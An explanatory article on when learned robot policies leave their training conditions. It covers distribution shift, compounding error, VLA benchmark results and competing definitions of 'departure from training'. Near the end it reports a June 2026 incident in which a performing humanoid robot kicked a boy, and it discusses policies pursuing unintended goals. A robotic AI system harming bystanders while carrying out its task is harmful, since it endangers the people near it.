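# Robot misbehaviour and departure from training: how to tell when a learned agent is doing a task it was not trained for

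## Background: learned policies, training data and why robots leave them

A learned robot policy is a rule that turns a robot's observations, together with any instruction, into its next action. Engineers fit this rule to data, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network, rather than writing it by hand. The robot is most reliable in situations that resemble the data. In a kitchen or a warehouse, it will eventually meet situations that do not, and it may then do something useless or dangerous. One proposal therefore defines robot misbehaviour as performing a task that the robot's training did not cover. This definition is appealing because it requires only a record of the training, not a list of forbidden acts.

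The problem affects even the most capable current policies for handling objects, which are vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes them as highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the phrasing of the instruction. Agia also argues that more data will not solve the problem, because everyday surroundings are open-ended and keep changing.

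### Putting a carrot on a plate

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested several VLAs on a robot arm beside a sink, with the instruction "put carrot on plate". They first trained the models on Bridge V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, then recorded ten demonstrations of the carrot task at their own sink and continued training on both sets together. They gave each model five attempts per condition. An attempt ended when the arm succeeded, when it reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or after 100 timesteps. In an earlier version of the task, from *OpenVLA* (2024), the plate was raised above its usual place at the bottom of the sink, so the arm had to change its path to avoid knocking the plate over.

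Each attempt is a rollout, which is one run of the policy from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The standard mathematical description of a rollout is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition rule and a reward. At the sink, a state includes the position of the carrot and the angles of the arm's joints, and an action is a small movement of the gripper. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities once the present state and action are known. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A rollout alternates between sampling an action from the policy and sampling the next state from the transition rule.

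Real robots cannot observe the full state. A camera image doesn't show the carrot's weight or how slippery its skin is, though both affect what happens next. Gao and colleagues therefore write the policy as a function of recent observations and the instruction. An engineer can retrain the policy, but the kitchen determines the starting states and the transition rule, and either can differ from those in the training data.

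### Two ways to obtain a policy

*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, divides training methods into imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot arm through the task many times while a computer records pairs of observation and action. Training then adjusts the policy, π, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(action | observation) over all recorded pairs. This is supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a network to label photographs.

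Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a numerical reward instead of demonstrations. The arm tries actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. *MARVL* (2026) calls designing the reward a central challenge, especially where frequent feedback is hard to supply. A reward of 1 for a carrot on the plate and 0 otherwise is easy to write down, but an arm that moves at random will almost never earn it, so it is often much simpler to show the arm what to do.

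The training method affects what "the conditions of training" means. The training distribution is the probability distribution of situations from which the training data came. Under behavioural cloning, the data come from situations that a competent demonstrator got into, which may include very few dropped carrots. Under reinforcement learning, they come from situations that the arm's own clumsier earlier policies got into, often in a simulator. A dropped carrot may therefore be far outside the arm's training in the first case and well inside it in the second.

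### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution the robot encounters in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) sorts shifts by which part of the data has changed. Let x be the input to a learned model and y the correct output.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images may have to work at night. In a label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. This happens when a pedestrian detector is used in a country where pedestrians are more common but look much the same as before. In a concept shift, the process that links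 inputs to outputs changes. For example, as a drone's actuators wear, a learned model of how the drone responds to commands can become dangerously inaccurate.

At the sink, a dimmer lamp would be a covariate shift, and a worn gripper motor would be a concept shift. The worn motor is harder to notice because the camera images may look normal until the carrot falls. Sinha and colleagues point out that methods for assessing a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs generally apply only to covariate shift.

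They also separate all of these from what they call functional uncertainty. A shift is a relation between two populations, and the natural way to describe its effect is with averages, such as a model's expected loss. Functional uncertainty concerns where a particular trained model's individual predictions deserve confidence, and that region is called the model's domain of competence.

A model can leave its domain of competence without any distribution shift, because it is trained on only a finite sample from the distribution. Suppose that one carrot in 200 is wet enough to slip out of the gripper, both in the lab and in use. The probability that ten demonstrations include no wet carrot is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%. In a thousand later runs, the arm will encounter about five wet carrots, and it may drop all of them even though the training and test distributions are identical.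 (The numbers are invented and don't account for whatever the arm learned from Bridge V2.) Agia makes the related point that a deployed policy's reliability depends both on whether a situation falls within the training distribution and on whether the training data are dense enough around it.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a distribution other than the training one, but Sinha and colleagues remark that the term has no generally agreed precise definition and that authors often leave its meaning implicit. Rival definitions can classify the same run differently. Sinha and colleagues also observe that people tend to use "OOD data" as a catch-all explanation for failures. If OOD means "whatever the model failed on", then defining misbehaviour as departure from training is true only because it is circular. Testing that definition requires measuring departure without looking at whether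 the robot failed.

They recommend judging the whole robot, not the learned model in isolation. A drone's vision system can miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar species with little effect on the flight, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. A table of the vision model's accuracy could count both errors equally. Judging the whole robot also takes into account that, unlike a stand-alone model, it must do something at every moment, even when a runtime monitor (a program that watches the running policy) reports that a component has become unreliable.

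### Compounding error

A robot policy's actions affect its next input, whereas an image classifier's labels have no influence on the next photograph it receives. A robot that starts in ordinary conditions can therefore leave its training distribution through its own actions. Suppose a gripper reaching for a carrot in a sink closes a centimetre too far to the left. The carrot rolls against the wall of the sink and comes to rest at an angle that no demonstration contains. Because the scene is now unfamiliar, the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the scene after that may be even less familiar.

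Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give it, the result is

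J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

A short argument, though not the full proof, shows where the square comes from. The probability of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. Before the first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it adds no extra cost. After it, the robot may be in a state that the expert never visited, where a low ε guarantees nothing, so the bound uses the maximum cost for every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T times Tε, or T²ε.

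This is a worst case, but not an empty one. Ross and colleagues report an exact formula, due to Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction problem where each prediction takes the previous output as its input: T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. It describes a chain in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip happens to cancel it. For a predictor that errs once in a thousand steps when its inputs are correct (ε = 0.001), the figures are:

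| Steps in the run (T) | Expected mistakes if inputs stay correct (Tε) | Expected mistakes in the chain | Worst-case bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |

At 100 steps, the limit for the carrot task, the chain produces 47 times as many mistakes as expected from the error rate on correct inputs. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

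Errors add up more slowly in tasks where an expert could recover from any single mistake with a small extra penalty, u. If the policy has error rate ε on the states that it visits itself, the total extra penalty over a run of T steps is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, to achieve a low error rate on those states. The learner runs its own policy, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions. Those labelled states are added to the training set, so the training data come to cover the states the robot actually visits.

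Later work has shown that the quadratic bound can also be too optimistic for robots. The bound counts a mistake whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for moves in a board game, but a gripper's position is continuous, and a learned policy will hardly ever match it exactly. ε is then close to 1, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error by distance instead. It proves that in some control problems, the error of a run exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the physical system is stable, so that the effects of a small push die away, and the expert is smooth and deterministic.

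Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, whose way of acting would destabilise the other system. A policy that imitates the data well must therefore destabilise one of them, although a policy that did nothing would keep both stable. In their simulation of such a system, random and zero commands ended with less error than any of the learned policies.

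The theorem covers only policies that are smooth, react only to the present state and have at most simple randomness. Many robot policies fall outside it because they use action chunking, predicting a short sequence of actions and executing several of them before taking in a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking prevents exponential growth in error when the system is stable without feedback, and that adding noise during the expert's demonstrations can do the same in some systems that lack this stability.

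It is less clear how much compounding error matters on ordinary tasks. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies on Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of runs and chunked policies in 89.2%. Policies that chose a fresh action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, reached 94.0%. The researchers attribute this partly to older observations being closer to the training data, because errors have had less time to build up in them. They also found other causes, including pauses in the human demonstrations, so the 20-point gap between the single-action and chunked policies does not measure compounding error alone.

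In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of compounding error on a simulated furniture-assembly task. With 100 demonstrations, compounding error substantially influenced which way of executing actions worked best. With 200 or more, it was a secondary factor. This result comes from one task in one simulator, but it fits the idea that a robot encounters fewer unfamiliar states when its training data covers more of them.

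### Two things that can come apart

Zeng and colleagues saw policies trained on human demonstrations fail most often in situations similar to those in the training data. The robot hovered over a table leg and repeated approach movements that the demonstrator had also made, but it never closed its gripper, so the run failed even though each movement was a reasonable copy of the training data. Conversely, Agia notes that a visible difference from the training data does not always make a policy fail. An arm beside a repainted sink may well put the carrot on the plate as before.

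One robot fails while doing familiar things, and another succeeds somewhere new. Such cases might be rare exceptions to a sound definition of misbehaviour as leaving the training distribution, or they might be common enough to make that definition wrong. If it is wrong, how closely are the two related?

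## Stating what the agent was trained to do

Comparing departure with misbehaviour requires a written statement of what the robot's training covered. "It learned to put carrots on plates" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the training covered baby carrots, red sinks or requests for "the orange object".

### Tasks and perturbations

Gao and colleagues define a task as three things:

τ = (p(s₀), l, R)

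Here p(s₀) is the probability distribution over starting states, l is the written instruction, and R is a success function that takes the full sequence of states and actions in a run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the carrot task, p(s₀) describes where the carrot, the plate and the arm begin, and l is "put carrot on plate". R returns 1 if the carrot lies stably on the plate, the gripper has let go of it and the arm hasn't knocked the plate over. In the experiments, a person watching the robot supplied the value of R.

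Changing any of the three parts produces a different task. This is a problem for the proposal that a robot misbehaves when it performs a task its training did not cover. Adding a salt shaker beside the carrot changes the distribution of starting states, so strictly speaking the task is new, and an arm that correctly puts the carrot on the plate would be misbehaving. To avoid this result, anyone who applies the proposal has to say which changes count.

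Gao and colleagues' scheme, ★-Gen, describes tasks as perturbations of a base task, which is one that somebody wants the robot to perform. A perturbation is visual if it changes the distribution of first images, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently to succeed. One change can be of several types, as when replacing a carrot with a ball changes the image, the instruction and the grasp. The three types give seven possible combinations, which the researchers divide into 22 finer axes, such as camera viewpoint and object position.

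The table below applies the scheme to the carrot. Each count covers 15 attempts, five by each of three VLAs: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0.

| Condition | First image | Instruction | Required motion | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | – | – | – | 12 of 15 |
| Corn and a salt shaker nearby | new | same | same | 10 of 15 |
| Red sink | new | same | same | 9 of 15 |
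| Camera moved | new | same | same | 1 of 15 |
| "lift carrot and place on plate" | same | new | same | 12 of 15 |
| Carrot described as the object on the counter | same | new | same | 0 of 15 |
| Carrot starts in the sink | new | same | new | 13 of 15 |
| Baby carrot | new | same | new | 2 of 15 |
| "put carrot in sink" | same | new | new | 13 of 15 |
| Ball instead of carrot | new | new | new | 4 of 15 |

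With 15 attempts per row, the difference between 12 successes and 10 means very little, but a fall from 12 to 1 is too large to attribute to chance. The models almost always failed when the camera was moved or when the instruction called the carrot "the object on the counter", although neither change affects the correct movement. When the carrot started in the sink, the arm had to reach somewhere else, yet the models did about as well as on the base task. So whether a change requires new behaviour is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the policy will succeed.

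The training data offers a plausible explanation for the odd result on "put carrot in sink", though Gao and colleagues did not test it. Bridge V2 contains demonstrations with the instruction "put cup from anywhere into sink", recorded at a slightly different sink. The request was therefore new relative to the base task but similar to a task in the larger dataset.

A purely behavioural change, such as making the carrot heavier or more slippery, is harder to spot because it affects neither the first image nor the instruction.

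The whole study covers 14 of the 22 axes in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. At the sink, Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials on four base tasks and 55 perturbations of them. The three models succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts at the base tasks (85%). They succeeded in 69 of 120 (58%) with distracting objects or a recoloured sink, 63 of 120 (53%) with objects in new positions, 14 of 60 (23%) when an object's size or shape changed, and 8 of 60 (13%) when the camera was moved. Five of those last eight successes came from one model on one task.

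Gao and colleagues conclude that purely visual changes generally reduce performance less than behavioural ones, except for changes in camera viewpoint. Models that handled one kind of visual change well also tended to handle other kinds well, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models, but the average correlation between changes from different categories was 0.02. These figures come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that a model's success with new tablecloths is a poor predictor of its success with new wording.

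The other case study used a two-armed robot, 17 base tasks such as folding a dress, and a private dataset of thousands of hours of demonstrations. One perturbation was to translate the instruction into another language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device handled this, while the two other models failed almost entirely. The effect of a change can therefore depend heavily on the policy.

### What each kind of change costs

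Trials on real robots are slow, so the finer comparisons come from simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 simulated tasks into 10,030 variants by varying the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background texture and image noise.

OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, succeeded in about 97% of runs on the unaltered tasks. New background textures, which a person looking at the scene might well have picked as the biggest change, lowered its success rate only to 93.3%. A changed camera view lowered it to 56.4%, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered it to 31.9%.

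Some of this depends on the robot's hardware. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper, so its view is unaffected when the main camera shifts. A version without the wrist camera scored just as well on new backgrounds (93.6%) but only 10.4% with a changed main camera.

By late 2026, the best models had closed most of these gaps. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report 94.6% across all seven kinds of change, the highest score in their comparison, after fine-tuning only on the unaltered tasks. Other recent models have different weak points. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) handles new starting poses very well but camera changes poorly. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of the older pattern, with backgrounds and lighting as the main weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives further results and warns that the categories differ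 in difficulty and make-up, so comparing them does not establish what causes the failures.

| Success rate on LIBERO-Plus (%) | Background | Camera | Starting pose | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, in Fei and colleagues | 93.3 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 69.6 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 55.6 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| *RoboSeed* | 94.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 80.0 |
| *ΔWAM* | 94.1 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 87.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 99.4 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 94.6 |

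No single ranking of changes from mild to severe holds for every policy, so measuring how much each change harms performance requires testing the specific policy that will be deployed.

LIBERO-Plus keeps the meaning of each task intact. A separate benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, includes variants that move the objects or change what the robot has to do. On LIBERO-Pro, Liang and colleagues' model scored 98.9% when only the phrasing changed, but 32.7% when the objects moved and 33.5% when the task changed. Those two lower scores were still the best in their comparison. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, point out that replaying a movement from training fails on both of these harder variants. In their tests, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on both, partly because some models largely ignore the instruction.

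The label on a change can be misleading. The same model scored 90.2% on "object layout" in LIBERO-Plus and 32.7% on "position" in LIBERO-Pro, though both categories include moved objects. Some "object layout" runs only add clutter, and those that move the target preserve its important relations to other objects. A useful record has to include which objects moved and how far.

*StellaVLA* (2026) also hints at why layout is hard. Giving its model a structured demonstration of the task as extra input added 23.5 percentage points over a baseline under camera changes and 14.7 under new starting poses, but only 0.1 when the layout changed. According to the paper, this is because the demonstrated procedure still applied after a camera change, but the demonstrated positions no longer matched a rearranged scene.

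Changes also reduce a policy's success more in combination than their separate effects predict. Suppose one change preserves 90% of a policy's successes and another preserves 80%. If the two don't interact, the policy should keep 72% of its successes when both are made. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per combination, and the success rates were consistently lower than this kind of multiplication predicts. A robot that passes every test of a single change may therefore still fail in a real kitchen, where the light, the camera and the clutter all differ at once.

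### Robots with very broad training

These comparisons all assume that someone can say which conditions the training included. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 58.1% of runs with a changed camera after training on the standard tasks, and in 95.4% after further training that included altered versions of those tasks. Whether a changed camera angle counts as a departure from training therefore depends on which version of the model is being tested.

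A generalist robot's training data can be too large and varied for anyone to determine whether it covers a given task. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring perturbations from a base task instead. For example, Bridge V2 contains the instruction "put carrot on plate" at the sink they replicated, but with a different carrot, a plate of another colour and quite different starting positions, so it is unclear whether the dataset covers their carrot task. The released version of OpenVLA, with no demonstrations from their sink, put the carrot on the plate in three of five attempts. When asked to put a plate in the sink, it produced largely meaningless movements. Gao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by recording demonstrations of each base task at their own sink and adding them to the training data, which a company can't do for every customer's kitchen.

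Training in stages makes it harder to state what an agent was trained to do. Before fine-tuning, the model that Liang and colleagues built had learned from about 2.5 million robot episodes and roughly 24 million still images, into which software drew a virtual arm, varying its pose and the camera's position relative to it. A moved camera on LIBERO-Plus therefore departs from the fine-tuning demonstrations but may not depart from the earlier training. The word "seen" also needs care, because in their real-robot tests it means that each object appeared somewhere in the fine-tuning data, while the combinations, layouts and instructions were new.

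Developers advertise such models' success on tasks they were not trained for. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a model from the company Physical Intelligence enabled a robot to fold laundry without seeing the task before. The model also followed instructions in unfamiliar environments, including for multi-stage work with kitchen appliances. In simulation, Xu and colleagues tested a pick-and-place policy on objects and surroundings that were both absent from training. The best versions succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 98% for familiar objects.

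If doing an untrained task is misbehaviour by definition, then the laundry-folding robot misbehaved by doing what its owner would want. A defender of the definition could reply that folding was not untrained, because the model combined skills it had already learned. This is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of "trained for" from what the data contain to what the policy can do after training on them, which reading the data won't reveal.

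Liang and colleagues gave their model new simulated instructions that reused familiar actions such as pressing, lifting and stacking. The model always chose correctly between pressing a stapler and lifting it, but it stacked three coloured blocks in the requested order in only 10.8% of attempts. Someone with only the training record would have had trouble predicting which task the model would fail.

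### Declaring the operating conditions instead

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by declaring the conditions in which the robot may work, called its operational design domain, whatever its training data contain. The term comes from automated driving, where the domain might restrict a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. As an invented example, the domain for the robot at the sink could allow one model of arm, a camera within a centimetre of its marked position, normal indoor lighting, rigid objects between 50 and 500 grams and six fixed instructions. It could also require that nobody's hands are in the sink.

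A list like this can replace the training record for everyday decisions about whether to run the robot. A technician can check the listed conditions with a ruler and a light meter. The list can include things missing from the training data, such as a red sink, if tests show they do no harm, and it can leave out things the policy practised with but still handles badly, such as baby carrots that it drops. Restricting the instructions also helps. Gao and colleagues note that weak understanding of language matters less when another program supplies a limited set of commands.

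The list of conditions records where the designer intends the robot to work, but evidence is still needed that the policy works there. A wet carrot can slip out of the gripper in a kitchen that meets every condition, and the robot can reach an unfamiliar state through its own mistakes while every condition still holds. Limits tested one at a time may be too generous when several conditions are near their limits at once, as the paired tests on LIBERO-Plus suggest. Somebody also has to notice when a condition stops holding, for instance because the camera was bumped.

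It is harder still to state what a generalist robot was trained to do. A list of tasks short enough to test properly would leave out most of what a buyer wants from a household robot, while a description as broad as "ordinary domestic tasks" would exclude almost nothing. The sensible compromise is probably for the developer to write a narrower list for each group of tasks it has tested, and to have the robot operate more cautiously outside those lists.

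### Who fixes the task?

So far the developer has written the success function, but users may want the robot to do something else. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) describes a woman called Sally whose assistive robot arm carries cups of liquid. To water her flowers, she starts the cup-carrying routine and turns the robot's wrist while the arm passes over the flower bed. The designers didn't plan for this, and the policy may react badly because tilting the cup counts as a failure in the cup-carrying task.

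Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining In-distribution States*, tried the idea with 18 people and a real arm, using small beads in place of water. Reinforcement learning had trained the policy to carry a cup to a goal, with a penalty for spilling. During the test, the policy moved the arm along the flower bed while the participant controlled only the roll of the wrist. The aim was to fill five containers evenly, ideally with 68 grams each. With bᵢ as the weight of beads in container i, the error was the total shortfall:

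φ = Σ max(68 − bᵢ, 0), summed over the five containers.

Every participant tried three versions. The first used the unaltered policy, and tilting the cup made the arm behave erratically and drift away from the centre of the flower bed. The second halted the arm whenever beads were spilling. This is sensible with hot tea, but it risks emptying the whole cup onto one flower. The third used Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA). In this method, a detector fitted to successful cup-carrying runs checks whether the current state is unfamiliar. If it is, the program gives the policy the most similar state from those runs instead of the real one. The policy then acts roughly as if the cup were upright, and the arm keeps moving along its usual path while the user pours.

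IODA produced much smaller errors than the unaltered policy and slightly smaller ones than the halting version (p ≈ 0.02), in less time. Participants also rated its behaviour as closest to what they had expected. The study had only 18 participants, 13 of them aged 18 to 24, and each made one attempt with each version, so the small advantage over halting needs more evidence than the large one over the unaltered policy.

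Formally, Sally has kept the robot's starting states but replaced its success function. Spilling water is misbehaviour under the developer's function, but under Sally's it counts in the run's favour if the water lands on flowers that still need it.

IODA also measures unfamiliarity against the successful runs a user could have watched, rather than against the training data. During reinforcement learning, the policy probably spilled many times before the penalty changed its behaviour. A tilted cup may be common in the training data even though no user has seen the robot tilt one.

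If the wrist turns by accident while the arm is carrying hot tea, the cup could be in exactly the same position as when Sally waters her flowers. IODA would keep the arm moving in both cases, which helps Sally but could scald someone when the cup holds tea. Comparing that state with the training data cannot distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what the person wants.

It therefore makes sense to let the user decide what counts as success, within limits the developer sets for everyone's safety. Sally may tip the cup over her flowers, but the developer can still forbid tipping it over a person, however the user describes the task.

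### What to record before deployment

- For each supported task, write down the starting states, the instructions and the success rule, and name the person who chose that rule.
- Describe the training data stage by stage, including camera positions, starting poses and objects. For reinforcement learning, add the reward and the simulator settings.
- List the changes that testers tried, with their sizes, the number of attempts and the number of successes. Include some combinations.
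- State the permitted operating conditions and say who or what will check each one while the robot is running.
- Specify what users may repurpose or control themselves, and which harms remain off limits whatever they ask for.
- Note the exact versions of the policy, the cameras and the arm, since a change to any of them can make the earlier test results out of date.

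## Choosing a definition of departure

A written record of a robot's training lets an engineer ask whether a particular use departs from that training. The answer depends on which of at least five workable definitions of "departs" the engineer chooses. Two compare the use with the training data, regardless of whether the robot succeeds. The other three are based on success, cost or goals, and involve the training data little or not at all. An engineer can easily switch between the two groups without noticing, which makes the proposal that misbehaviour is departure from training look stronger than it is.

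### Five definitions

Suppose the arm at the sink from the earlier example is given the instruction "put carrot on plate". Let s be a state, π the policy, and P_train and P_use the distributions of states in training and in use.

Under the distribution definition, use departs from training if the two populations differ by more than some tolerance δ:

D(P_train, P_use) > δ

Here D is any measure of distance between distributions. The tolerance is necessary because no two months in a kitchen are identical. A single run can't show whether a departure has occurred, because one dim image of the sink might come from a kitchen with a weaker bulb or from the original kitchen on a dark afternoon.

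The rarity definition does apply to a single moment. A state is a departure if the training data contain little or nothing like it:

p_train(s) < η

Here p_train(s) is the probability density of the training data around s, and η is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how arbitrary that choice can be in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened small photographs in steps and measured a neural network's accuracy on them. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, and no step clearly marks where the photographs left the training distribution. They also cite a finding that new images almost never lie within the region spanned by the training images, even when both come from the same source. A strict enough threshold would classify every new image as a departure.

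The competence definition asks whether the policy can still cope. For an image classifier f, Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A robot's individual actions are seldom right or wrong on their own, so Caglar, Panicker and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Behaviors in Dynamic Off-Road Autonomous Systems*, use a competence set C, which contains the states in which a policy's actions are useful. They leave "useful" open. One way to pin it down is by the chance of eventual success:

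C = {s : Pr(R = 1 | π continues from s) ≥ q}

R is the success function from the task's definition. A state is a departure if it lies outside C. With q = 0.9, the state where a carrot rests against the sink wall is in C if the arm would still get the carrot onto the plate from there in at least nine of ten attempts. Retraining the policy changes C even if the kitchen stays the same.

The cost definition returns to populations. If J(π, P) is the expected cost of a run under conditions drawn from P, use departs from training when

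J(π, P_use) > J(π, P_train) + Δ

for some agreed margin Δ. Guérin and colleagues mention a version for classifiers, in which a set of images counts as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a fixed threshold. For robots, this definition is the basis of a statistical test described in the next section but one.

Finally, the goal definition applies when the intended success rule R and another rule R′ agreed in training, but in use the policy reliably satisfies R′ and fails R. One run is rarely enough to identify R′. An arm that puts the carrot in the sink may be aiming for the sink or for the lowest flat surface, or it may have missed the plate.

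| Definition | What one needs to know | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: D(P_train, P_use) > δ | Samples from training and from use, and a distance between them | A population of runs |
| Rarity: p_train(s) < η | The training data, and a measure of similarity | One moment; a whole run if someone chooses how to combine its moments |
| Competence: s ∉ C | The success rule, and what the policy would do from s | One moment, though the answer usually comes later |
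| Cost: J(π, P_use) > J(π, P_train) + Δ | The cost of enough runs in both conditions | A population of runs |
| Goal: R′ achieved, R failed | The intended rule, and runs in which R and R′ disagree | Usually several varied runs |

Authors use the same terms for different definitions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer, because it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against. It redefines the term by whether one can rely on the model's predictions, and so uses the rarity definition's name for the competence definition. The meaning of "scope" also varies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is outside the model's scope if the network's internal activity lacks the features that its predictions normally rely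 on. An input that the network handles correctly without those features would be out of scope under this definition but in scope under the one used by Guérin and colleagues.

Departure can also be measured against a declared list of operating conditions, which may not match the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic images, made for training runway detectors, against the range of positions and angles in which their system was meant to work. Only about 64% of the images fell inside that range, so an aircraft could be in a situation that the training set covers well but the operating conditions forbid. The researchers deleted the images outside the range before training.

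Dario and colleagues also recommend that a detector of unfamiliar inputs use only the inputs. Many existing detectors use the network's internal activity instead. When one of those raises an alarm, nobody can tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the network processed a familiar one incorrectly.

### The same five cases under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five cases. In the distribution and cost columns, each case is assumed to be typical of the robot's use, since neither definition applies to a single run. The last column uses the ordinary meaning of misbehaviour, which is behaviour that fails at the intended task, or harms it or the people around the robot.

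| Case | Distribution | Rarity | Competence | Cost | Goal | Misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting; the carrot reaches the plate | Departure | Departure | None | None | None | No |
| New vegetable, placed correctly | Departure | Departure | None | None | None | No |
| Carrot dropped under familiar conditions | None | None | Departure, if a drop was likely from that state | None, if drops are no more common than in training | None | Yes |
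| Carrot put neatly in the sink, not on the plate | Depends on the scene | Depends on the scene | Departure | Departure, if rarer in training | Departure, if varied runs confirm it | Yes |
| Bystander hurt while the robot works as designed | Only if the state includes bystanders | Only if the state includes bystanders | Only if R counts injuries | Only if cost counts injuries | None | Yes |

Under the distribution and rarity definitions, both runs in which nothing went wrong count as departures, but the dropped carrot does not. Loosening the thresholds could stop new lamps and new vegetables from counting, but the drop would still not count, because it happened in conditions familiar from training.

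The cost definition also does not count the drop as a departure, but for a different reason. It requires cost to rise, so a policy that dropped three carrots in ten during testing and still drops three in ten has not departed. A buyer would probably still want to know about the drops. An absolute limit on cost would catch this policy, but the definition would then no longer refer to training.

The carrot in the sink is a problem for the rarity definition because the movement may be very familiar. Bridge V2 includes demonstrations of putting a cup into a sink, so a program that only compares images could rate a gripper lowering something into one as quite ordinary. The mistake is that the movement doesn't match the instruction. A rarity detector that compares both might flag it, if its similarity measure gives the wording enough weight.

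Guérin and colleagues measured how well the unfamiliarity of an image predicts that a classifier will mislabel it. For each of three datasets and two network designs, they mixed ordinary test images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. Some of the unfamiliar sets showed objects outside the network's list of classes, which it can't label correctly. Even with these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on ordinary images. It missed more when the added images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and in those tests it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

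The exact percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers added, and a classifier's mistakes don't compound the way a robot's do. But better detection can't fix this, because the simulated detector already identified unfamiliar images perfectly. One of the networks also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Those images can't count as departures under any definition based on distance from the training data.

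### The robot that kicked a child in June 2026

The last row of the table describes a real worry about humanoid robots that perform in public. On 1 June 2026, a robot giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, performing near children without clear barriers. TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy was not seriously injured and that his parents went to the police.

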